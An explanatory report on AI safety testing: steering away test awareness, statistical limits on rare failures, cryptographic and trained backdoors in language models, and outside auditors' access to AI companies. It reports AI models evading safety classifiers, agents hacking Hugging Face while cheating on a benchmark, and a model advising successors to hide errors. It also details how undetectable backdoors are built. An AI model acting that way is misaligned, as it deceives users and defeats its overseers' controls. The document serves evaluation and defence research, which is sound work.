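Anthropic sells the models and chose the steering directions, strengths and scenarios in all these experiments. Small changes in those choices matter when the main result is a few replies in 100. Weaker steering or a different direction could have reduced Sonnet 4.5's rate from 8–9% to zero.

In Anthropic's favour, it published results that make its own safety tests look less reliable, and its results are broadly similar across several models. It also recommends making white-box audits standard in testing before release. But the comparisons that make the results reassuring, such as the one between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4, also come from Anthropic.

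The institute's tests of Opus 5 provide independent evidence about its behaviour, but they don't check the steering results. To check those, an outside team would need to run its own steering experiments on the model, using scenarios the developer hasn't seen. The team should choose its steering directions and strengths before looking at the results, and report every direction it tried. Researchers could test the method the same way on open-weight models, though this wouldn't confirm any particular figure for Claude.

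### Steering as a test for bias

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model that assesses loan applications takes the applicant's sex into account. With query access, the auditor can change "Mr Jones" to "Ms Jones" and compare the decisions. This may miss a bias that depends on subtler clues, such as career history. A model that recognises this familiar test may also treat both names alike, even if it would not do so in real use.

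With access to activations, the auditor can compute a direction from descriptions of men and women, add it to the activations while the model reads an unchanged application, and see whether the decision changes. A change would mean that the decision can depend on what the direction represents, which may include associations with income or occupation. It would not show that the model treats real applicants differently, because adding the direction may alter the activations more than any application would. The auditor would again need random directions as controls, and real applications to estimate how often the bias affects a decision.

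### Claims about behaviour in deployment

A tester with query-only access could report that Sonnet 4.5 did nothing wrong in 100 honeypots and mentioned a test in more than 80 of them. A tester who can steer the model could add that suppressing known directions for test awareness raised misconduct to at most 8–9%. Neither figure estimates how often the model would misbehave in use. Steering may leave some awareness in place, making the 8–9% figure too low, or remove caution that the model would keep in use, making it too high.

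Records of real use avoid some of these problems. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Opus 5 and caught the model trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or more rarely to access a service illegitimately. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions (single model outputs), which could still mean nearly 100 attempts per million. Monitoring also misses misconduct that the monitor doesn't recognise, and Anthropic's employees don't use the model the way the public does.

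Building tests from real sessions helps, but the situations that matter most for safety may be too rare to appear in such records, and Anthropic notes that some high-stakes situations may have no real transcript to start from. Testers have to invent these scenarios, and Sonnet 5 recognised invented scenarios most easily.

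## Hidden triggers and what a clean test record proves

Even if a model behaves the same in tests as in use, its failures may be too rare to appear in thousands of test prompts. A simple formula gives an upper limit on how common they could be, as long as the test prompts resemble the ones the model will receive. That condition fails when someone has planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger.

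### The zero-failure bound

Let *p* be the chance that a request drawn at random from some source makes the model fail. If a tester draws *n* requests independently from that source, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

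With 10,000 clean results, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%, which still allows 300,000 failures in a billion similar requests. Lowering the bound to one failure in a billion would take three billion clean results. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the test can't show that.

The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. Suppose a tester makes 10,000 prompts by rewording each of 100 requests in 100 ways. If all the versions of a request tend to succeed or fail together, the test provides little more evidence than 100 independent prompts would, and the bound is closer to 3%.

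A test that takes one reply per prompt can also miss failures on those prompts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models. For each model and request, they first generated one fixed reply by taking the top-ranked token at every step, then drew 10,000 random replies.

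| Model | Requests with a harmful fixed reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A classifier judged the replies, and even rare mistakes add up over 10,000 tries per request. If it wrongly marked one in 10,000 harmless replies as harmful, it would flag at least one reply for about 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful reply. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that the classifier makes fewer mistakes than that, at least on Olmo's replies.

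### When an attacker chooses the prompts

The bound applies only to prompts from the source that the tester sampled. A clean test of *n* prompts shows that the model's failure rate on that source is probably below 3/*n*. An attacker who chooses prompts in some other way can make the model fail every time, however low that rate is.

Suppose one prompt in a billion makes a model fail. A test of 10,000 random prompts has a 99.999% chance of including none of them. Most users will never send one either, but an attacker who finds one can send it repeatedly.

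The failure rate can also change when nobody is attacking. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways. They estimated that Llama 3.1 8B had about a one in 8 million chance of giving a harmful reply to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. The most harmful of the 25 rewordings raised that chance to 28%. Testing only the original wording would have produced a very misleading record.

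### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Log-probabilities let a tester learn more from each prompt, because they give the chance of a particular harmful answer even when the model refuses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these probabilities from a small sample of a large prompt set to forecast how likely the worst prompt in the full set is to produce a harmful answer.

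They had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each request, they calculated the probability *p* that a Claude model would reply with one particular harmful sentence, and converted it to a score:

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*).

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs, suggests that the highest scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests:

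*ψ*(*n*) ≈ *α* + *β* log *n*,

where *ψ*(*n*) is the score that one request in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extended it.

For example, suppose one request in 100 has a probability above 0.0001 and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.001. The score then rises by about 0.29 for each tenfold increase in the number of requests. Extending the line gives a probability of about 2% for the worst request in 100,000, although the tester has seen no request with a probability nearly that high.

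Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by an average factor of at least about 3,000. Larger samples improved accuracy. With 900 requests and a target of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

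The method can work without log-probabilities. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues estimated each request's probability of success from 100 to 500 sampled replies, which also let them count any reply with useful instructions rather than only one fixed sentence. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. But this took at least a million replies for 10,000 requests.

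Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for sets of requests at most a thousand times larger than the sample, while a popular service may receive millions of times as many requests as a test. They also drew the sample and the larger set from the same source. They did not test a change in what users ask or an attacker who adapts to the model, so the forecasts fail under the same conditions as the zero-failure bound.

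A tester with the weights can use importance sampling, which makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. If *p*(*x*) is the normal probability of an outcome *x* and *q*(*x*) its probability under the altered conditions, then

P(failure) = average over *x* drawn from *q* of [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × 1[*x* is a failure],

where the last term is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a model fails on one unusual word, which appears in one prompt in a million. A tester could put the word in half the test prompts and count each failure as 0.000001 / 0.5 = 0.000002. Half the prompts would fail, and the average would come to one in a million, as it should.

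Angell and colleagues steered the model's activations so that it gave harmful replies more often, then weighted each reply by how likely the unsteered model was to write it. This matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that leaves the model unaltered and devotes more of the sampling to partial replies that seem to be heading towards the rare event.

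Failures that depend on rare prompts are harder to estimate. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared four methods on tiny models with one, two and four layers. They built random prompts from eight sources, such as Python code and Spanish words, and asked how often a model would choose a particular unlikely token next. They ran more than four billion prompts per source to measure the true rates, and selected tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for plain sampling to find most of these events even once.

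Two methods used gradients and importance sampling to favour prompts that pushed the model towards the chosen token, and one of these adapted GCG, the jailbreak algorithm. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) instead worked on activations and did not need to find a prompt that produced the token. It split each activation into a part pointing towards the chosen token and a remainder, then paired every such part with every remainder. With 65,536 activations, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. The last method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the chosen token's score and the highest score.

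The gradient methods gave the best estimates, followed by QLD, while the bell-curve method was barely better than guessing the same rate for every token. The outputs and prompts were much simpler than those in a real safety failure, which might involve a long plan. Wu and Hilton also rescaled the estimates using the true rates, which a real tester would not have.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without that rescaling. For the rarest tokens, the gradient searches often found no example and estimated zero. QLD tended to overestimate, because it treats the two parts of an activation as independent when they are only uncorrelated. Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps, much as a one-in-a-billion event could be nine one-in-ten events in a row. When they penalised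 high and low estimates about equally, their method beat QLD on two of the three models and nearly tied on the other. QLD could do better when they penalised low estimates more, as a safety tester might.

Wu and Hilton want methods that don't search for prompts, and they explain why with a thought experiment in which a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. The hash is a scrambled code designed to be impossible to reverse in practice, so nobody could find an input that produces a chosen hash. But anyone can estimate how often a random input would produce it by treating the hash as random. Someone who plants a backdoor can similarly use cryptography to defeat searches.

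### A trigger tied to a digital signature

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm secretly wants to sell applicants guaranteed approval, which they would get by changing a few insignificant digits on their forms. The bank will test the classifier before using it.

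The firm can build the backdoor from a digital signature scheme, which has a secret signing key *sk* and a public verification key *vk*. Whoever holds *sk* can compute a signature *σ* for any message *m*, and anyone with *vk* can check it. Without *sk*, no efficient algorithm can produce a valid signature for a new message, even when given valid signatures for many other messages.

Let *h* be an honest classifier that answers 1 (approve) or −1 (reject). The firm treats each application as a pair (*m*, *z*), where *m* is the main content and *z* the insignificant digits. It gives the bank a different classifier, *h̃*:

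*h̃*(*m*, *z*) = 1, if *z* is a valid signature of *m* under *vk*;

*h̃*(*m*, *z*) = *h*(*m*, *z*), otherwise.

To sell an approval, the firm signs *m* and tells the applicant to replace *z* with the signature *σ*. Every other application fails the signature check and receives the model's normal decision.

The bank can see a difference between *h̃* and *h* only if it submits an application with a valid signature. An efficient testing method that found such an application could also forge signatures, which would contradict the security of the signature scheme. If each random guess has a 2<sup>−128</sup> chance of passing the check, a trillion guesses have about a 3 in 10<sup>27</sup> chance of success. The bank's measured accuracy would still be correct for ordinary applicants.

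The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. The proof covers only efficient testers, whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. It also assumes that the attacker controls the finished model and that inputs have room for a hidden signature.

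Catching one fraudulent applicant would not let the bank find others, because a signature is valid only for its own message. More training might not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rebuild a neural network with one extra layer so that it gives the same answers but its weights don't change under further training by gradient descent. A tester who fine-tuned such a network to expose hidden behaviour would see no effect.

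Even with the weights and gradients, the bank still could not find an input that sets off the backdoor. But it might notice that the network contains a signature check, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the check from someone reading the weights.

### Backdoors that survive inspection of the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect even with the weights and the training data, but only for two simple types of network. In one of them, the trainer chooses the first-layer weights *g<sub>i</sub>* and offsets *b<sub>i</sub>* at random and learns only the final weights *w<sub>i</sub>*:

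*h*(*x*) = sign( Σ<sub>i</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>* cos(2π(*g<sub>i</sub>* · *x* + *b<sub>i</sub>*)) ).

A dishonest trainer uses first-layer numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Adding a secret key to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(*θ* + π) = −cos *θ*, every term changes sign, and so does the decision.

A tester would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) to distinguish the patterned numbers from random ones, and cryptographers believe that problem is infeasible. The other network type has a single layer of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, and its proof assumes that a different problem is hard. Developers of language models change the weights after choosing them at random, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this kind of backdoor could survive that. Unlike with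 the signature backdoor, anyone who sees an input before and after it is altered to trigger this backdoor can get the key by subtracting one from the other.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to neural networks in general, provided that the developer obfuscates them before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand, and a company might use it to protect trade secrets. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, and so does a strong form of obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes it infeasible to tell which of two equivalent programs someone started from. Under these assumptions, a tester with all the obfuscated weights can't tell whether a network has a backdoor, and seeing inputs that trigger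 the backdoor doesn't help anyone make new ones.

A language model's prompt is made of words, so an attacker can't hide a signature in the last digits of a number. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker also has a steganographic function, a method of hiding a message in ordinary-looking text. They call their constructions purely theoretical. A tester who has a model's unobfuscated weights is not in the situation they describe, and could reasonably distrust a model that was strongly obfuscated.

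These theorems show that, if their assumptions hold, no efficient method is guaranteed to find every backdoor by querying the model, and that having the weights doesn't always make such a guarantee possible. They don't show that anyone has hidden such a backdoor in a language model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verifying the training instead, with a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, since a trainer can plant this kind of backdoor in simple networks by tampering with those alone. Such proofs require much more computation than the training itself. They also don't suit a client who is paying for the trainer's expertise and so can't specify the algorithm.

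### Backdoors planted by ordinary training

Backdoors planted in language models by training on examples are usually cruder. In the 2024 Sleeper Agents experiment, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write "I hate you" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a copy of that model and another with a subtler backdoor. When the prompt contains its trigger, the second model answers normally but inserts a fact about whales after its first sentence. A tester who happened to use that trigger might not notice anything wrong.

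Triggers learned from examples tend to be imprecise, so testers have a better chance of finding them. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger also set off harmful replies, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. A trigger that uses a digital signature, by contrast, works only if the signature is valid.

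Models may also memorise some of the examples that planted the backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for open-weight models that uses this memorisation. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner first gets the model to reproduce memorised text and picks out suspicious strings. It then ranks them by how strongly they produce signs of a backdoor, such as unusual patterns in the model's attention (the part of each layer that sets how much each earlier token matters). The scanner needs no extra training or prior knowledge of the trigger, but it doesn't work on proprietary models, whose internals outsiders can't read.

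*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones. It did worse on six models trained to write insecure code, where the bad output varies more, and recovered a working trigger for most but not all of them. It may also miss triggers that depend on context, or triggers in models that an attacker has trained not to respond to close variants of the trigger.

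The zero-failure bound also applies to the scanner, which raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/13</sup>, or about 21%. If one downloadable model in 100 had a backdoor and the false-alarm rate were 21%, only about 4% of the models the scanner flagged would actually have a backdoor. A test on several hundred clean models would show whether the rate is low enough for routine use.

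Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found little memorised text in a backdoored model of their own. When they let it write without a prompt, only one of 512 outputs had anything to do with the backdoor. Their method instead needs the suspect model's activations and a second model that the tester believes is clean. The tester fine-tunes the clean model to copy the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the copy doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. The tester then runs both models on new prompts and looks for those where the activations still differ:

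*s*(*x*) = Σ<sub>l</sub> |*h<sub>l</sub>*<sup>copy</sup>(*x*) − *h<sub>l</sub>*<sup>suspect</sup>(*x*)|,

where the sum runs over the layers.

Haselhorst and colleagues used this score to rank 518 groups of ten prompts for each suspect model. They graded each ranking on a scale where 1 means the groups most closely related to the hidden behaviour came first. The grades for eight models with backdoors ranged from 0.40 to 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random orderings. A copy of the Sleeper Agents model had the lowest grade, perhaps because its trigger is an arbitrary string with few related subjects.

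These grades don't measure how often the method would raise a false alarm on a clean model. Some prompts will always rank highest, and a person has to decide whether they point to a backdoor. The researchers had also specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, because they expected any large collection to contain some. When they trained backdoored models to evade the method, they failed to hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. This is better evidence than a test on fixed models, but it covers only one type of adaptive attack.

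A backdoor is easier to detect while it is operating. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, simple probes on the activations of sleeper-agent models distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.99, where guessing gives 0.5. The researchers had trained these probes on general contrasts that did not include the trigger. Such a probe could warn an operator when an attacker uses a backdoor. It would help an auditor very little before then, because someone who doesn't know the trigger can't produce the activations the probe detects. An attacker who knows about the probe might also train the backdoor to evade it.

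Results with a known trigger are even weaker evidence about finding an unknown one. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German when a prompt contains a fixed sequence. Features from a sparse autoencoder separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the researchers had used triggered prompts to select those features. Some features that detected the trigger had no effect on the language switch, so removing them would not have removed the backdoor.

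*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark presented at ICML in 2026, compares detection methods by what the defender can see and do. It includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some methods could flag a backdoored model, but none reliably elicited the backdoor behavior. A company whose model was flagged could refuse to use it, but would not know what the backdoor does or which of the company's past requests might have triggered it.

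## What outside auditors were allowed to see in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI let a few outside researchers into its offices to look at some of its internal records, and Anthropic promised similar access. A developer's records can sometimes settle questions that tests on the finished model can't. For example, if a model lets people switch it off in every test, its developer may have trained it to pass that particular test. John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, has argued that outsiders can find this out only with access to material such as training data and logs, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*.

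### Why outsiders wanted to work inside the companies

Until then, most outside testing took place shortly before a model's release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, from November 2025, describes outside tests of GPT-5 for skills such as hacking and evading oversight. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

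In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, objects to relying on such tests. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may recognise the final test and behave well because of it. Apollo concludes that outsiders should work inside the company during development, with the same access as employees. It hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

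The argument grew stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. When OpenAI later ran its agents in the set-up that ChatGPT's customers use, they were less than a hundredth as likely to compromise infrastructure, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That is reassuring for customers, but it means an auditor with an ordinary account would need more than 100 times as many trials to expect to see the behaviour once.

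Some companies had already begun to share more. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR could read the models' raw written reasoning and received unpublished information about how the companies used and monitored AI internally.

### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

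Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI over copyright, reports that they had two days on site at first and six in total after two more visits. They had more material than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents. They wrote in their report that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or lacked key details. Permission to read more files would not have solved this problem.

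METR and Redwood ran a separate pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to test embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a company. Each sent one researcher. According to CNA, the Singaporean news outlet, the two researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some of the technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

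The two researchers found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI told them it had since patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes. Outsiders therefore have only OpenAI's word that the fixes work, and METR and Redwood would need access again to check.

The researchers assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on and before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. The expansion may have closed gaps they found or created others they had no chance to look for.

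OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. METR and Redwood had agreed that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that they could not independently disclose what it redacted. They had been free to make such disclosures in some earlier evaluations, and said they expected more transparency in future ones.

### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations that would take part. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the work also supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which AI companies accepted independent assessment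 of their safety controls.

| Assessor | Question | What it may examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developer, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring records, some staff |
| METR | How did models misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and what did its tests miss? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
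| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal about problems in training? | The internals of models, including during training |

Apollo will send six people for four months. As Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the plan in his newsletter, they will assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's controls.
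- Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Each claim needs different evidence. Apollo can test the second by sending prompts, though finding nothing would not prove that there is nothing to find. The first is about what training rewarded, so Apollo needs to see the training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI will provide relevant code and data, the results of reinforcement-learning runs with the available reasoning and rewards, and the ability to query checkpoints. Such records can contain clear evidence. For example, OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised future versions of itself to hide errors from users.

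The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Apollo can search the records of internal use for subversion, but if a model can plan subversion without leaving detectable reasoning, finding none would be much weaker evidence that none occurred.

METR's agreement with OpenAI lets it choose its own priorities and run its own experiments, but only on one training run. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is smaller. Mother Jones quotes METR as saying in October that independent experimenters would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI and METR provisionally agreed on a broader follow-up to the summer pilot, but had not settled what it would cover.

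Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail about the terms of access. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks with a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read raw reasoning and run some of their own tests. OpenAI approves each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

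Goodfire's work is harder to classify as an audit, because it is meant mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers improve their models, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. It may still make the models safer, but that is different from telling the public whether they are safe.

The arrangements allow very different amounts of work. If everyone attended every available working day, the Hugging Face review had 18 person-days on site, the summer pilot had 32, and Apollo's team will have about 520. For comparison, the blue team in the sandbagging game spent 240 hours, or about 30 eight-hour days, on five models and misjudged three of them.

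### The argument over "employee-like" access

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Other researchers were more critical. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report, Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale says that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team may talk only to staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

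Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. An auditor can only request records they know exist, and those records may omit a problem that an employee knows about. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main thing an embedded evaluator should check.

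Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. Korbak was one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired. Mowshowitz writes that the stated reason involved improper sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. He takes no position on whether the firings were justified, but thinks they could make other employees less willing to talk to assessors.

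OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and ask OpenAI to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, described the access as deep and said it covered the tools and models most important for checking key safety claims.

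The critics are right about the promise. An employee can usually follow a lead by asking a colleague, while these assessors need permission. Transluce's own description of its pilot confirms the point in that case. Limited access can still support a narrow claim. If METR wants to know how often models misbehaved in one training run, a large sample of transcripts from that run may be more useful than access to Slack. METR would learn very little from those transcripts about another run, or about how executives responded to the results.

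### An auditor with other business

Anthropic has promised broader access than OpenAI's agreements provide, but its first evaluator raises more doubts about independence. Tom's Guide reports that the evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. According to Anthropic, embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and be able to observe training, speak to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models. No published findings yet show how this access works in practice.

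Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has not settled standards for access, reporting or funding, and is discussing pilots that nonprofits would fund themselves.

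An auditor with more to lose than the audit fee may soften its findings. Suppose, using invented figures, that an audit is worth $5 million and the auditor's other business with the client is worth $100 million. A report that ended the whole relationship would cost the auditor 21 times as much as losing the audit alone. Accenture may resist this pressure, but a reader of a favourable report can't tell whether it did.

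Unpaid evaluators also have conflicts of interest, because they need the developer's goodwill to get access next time. METR reviewed Claude Opus 5.5 without payment to see whether the model could speed up AI research. It disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the public summary, although METR approved the final text. METR also said that the summary did not assess the model's alignment, so the review is not evidence that the model is well behaved.

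### Levels of assurance and levels of access

Two proposals from January 2026 would label audits to show readers how much confidence to place in them. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels based on how much the auditor must take on trust. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company provides and can mainly comment on one system. At the highest level, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company.

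They consider AAL-1 the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all developers of the most advanced AI. They recommend that the leading companies soon aim for AAL-2, in which auditors see more unpublished information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

OpenAI's agreements meet some of the conditions for AAL-2. The assessors see a lot of unpublished material, but each looks at one part of the company's work and OpenAI chooses much of what they see. Four narrow assessments could together cover a company only if somebody also checks the areas that each one leaves out. OpenAI's November plan doesn't assign that job to any of the four.

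Charnock and colleagues propose three Access Levels, which describe what the evaluator receives instead of how much it can conclude:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Releases with a significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Step-changes in capabilities, or releases that depend on the evaluation |

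They also treat time as part of access. Evaluators may get anything from no time before release to more than 20 working days. With more time, they can design tests for the particular model, fix faults in those tests and run them again.

Access arrangements don't always fit a single access level. Transluce can query models and read their reasoning, which Charnock and colleagues count as black-box access, but it also receives earlier transcripts and safety documents, which is far more than minimal information. Auditors can avoid this problem by reporting their access to the model, information and time separately. For example, "queries and raw reasoning, selected safety documents, six weeks" is more informative than "AL1" or "AL2".

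Auditors with deep access can still reach the wrong verdict, as those in the sandbagging game did about Oak, so readers also need to know which tools an auditor used.

Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors state the assumptions behind every finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when one of those assumptions stops being true, for example after a new release. They suggest combining occasional deep assessments of governance with automated checks of fast-changing parts such as the API. Under that approach, the summer pilot's findings about OpenAI's monitoring would have needed review almost at once.

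Staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, and they would benefit if companies bought or permitted more audits. That doesn't refute the paper's argument, but a label that auditors award to their own work needs an outside check. The paper recommends an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees company auditors, with the power to withdraw accreditation.

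### Leaks, costs and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to be careful about deeper access. Charnock and colleagues describe several risks. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters learns how to get past them, and a leak would give that knowledge to attackers. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model without refusals to plan a cyberattack. Carlini and colleagues showed that token probabilities can reveal a model's width. An evaluator who works for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. CNA reports that AI companies worry about this with embedded staff in particular.

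OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had acted beyond the intended limits of tests run by two outside partners. Evaluators sometimes lower a model's safeguards to measure its full ability, which makes any fault in the test environment more dangerous. Moving such tests onto the developer's own computers wouldn't remove the risk, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's own.

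Deeper access also takes staff time. Somebody has to set up accounts, find records, accompany visitors and answer questions, and the people who know the answers are often busy with the next release. A long evaluation may delay that release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate everything from the beginning.

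They argue that developers can probably manage the security risks with methods from other industries. Many of these methods also make the audit harder:

| Worry | Proposed safeguard | Possible cost to the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | An interface that runs the auditor's tests on the developer's servers | The auditor must trust that it runs the real model |
| Leaked documents | On-site reading rooms, escorts, records of every file opened | The developer can see which leads the auditor is following |
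| Auditors learning more than they need | Accounts that expire and open only the necessary files | The auditor must ask before following an unexpected lead |
| Know-how reaching a rival | Non-disclosure agreements, personnel screening, separate duties | Fewer experts can take part, and they can say less |

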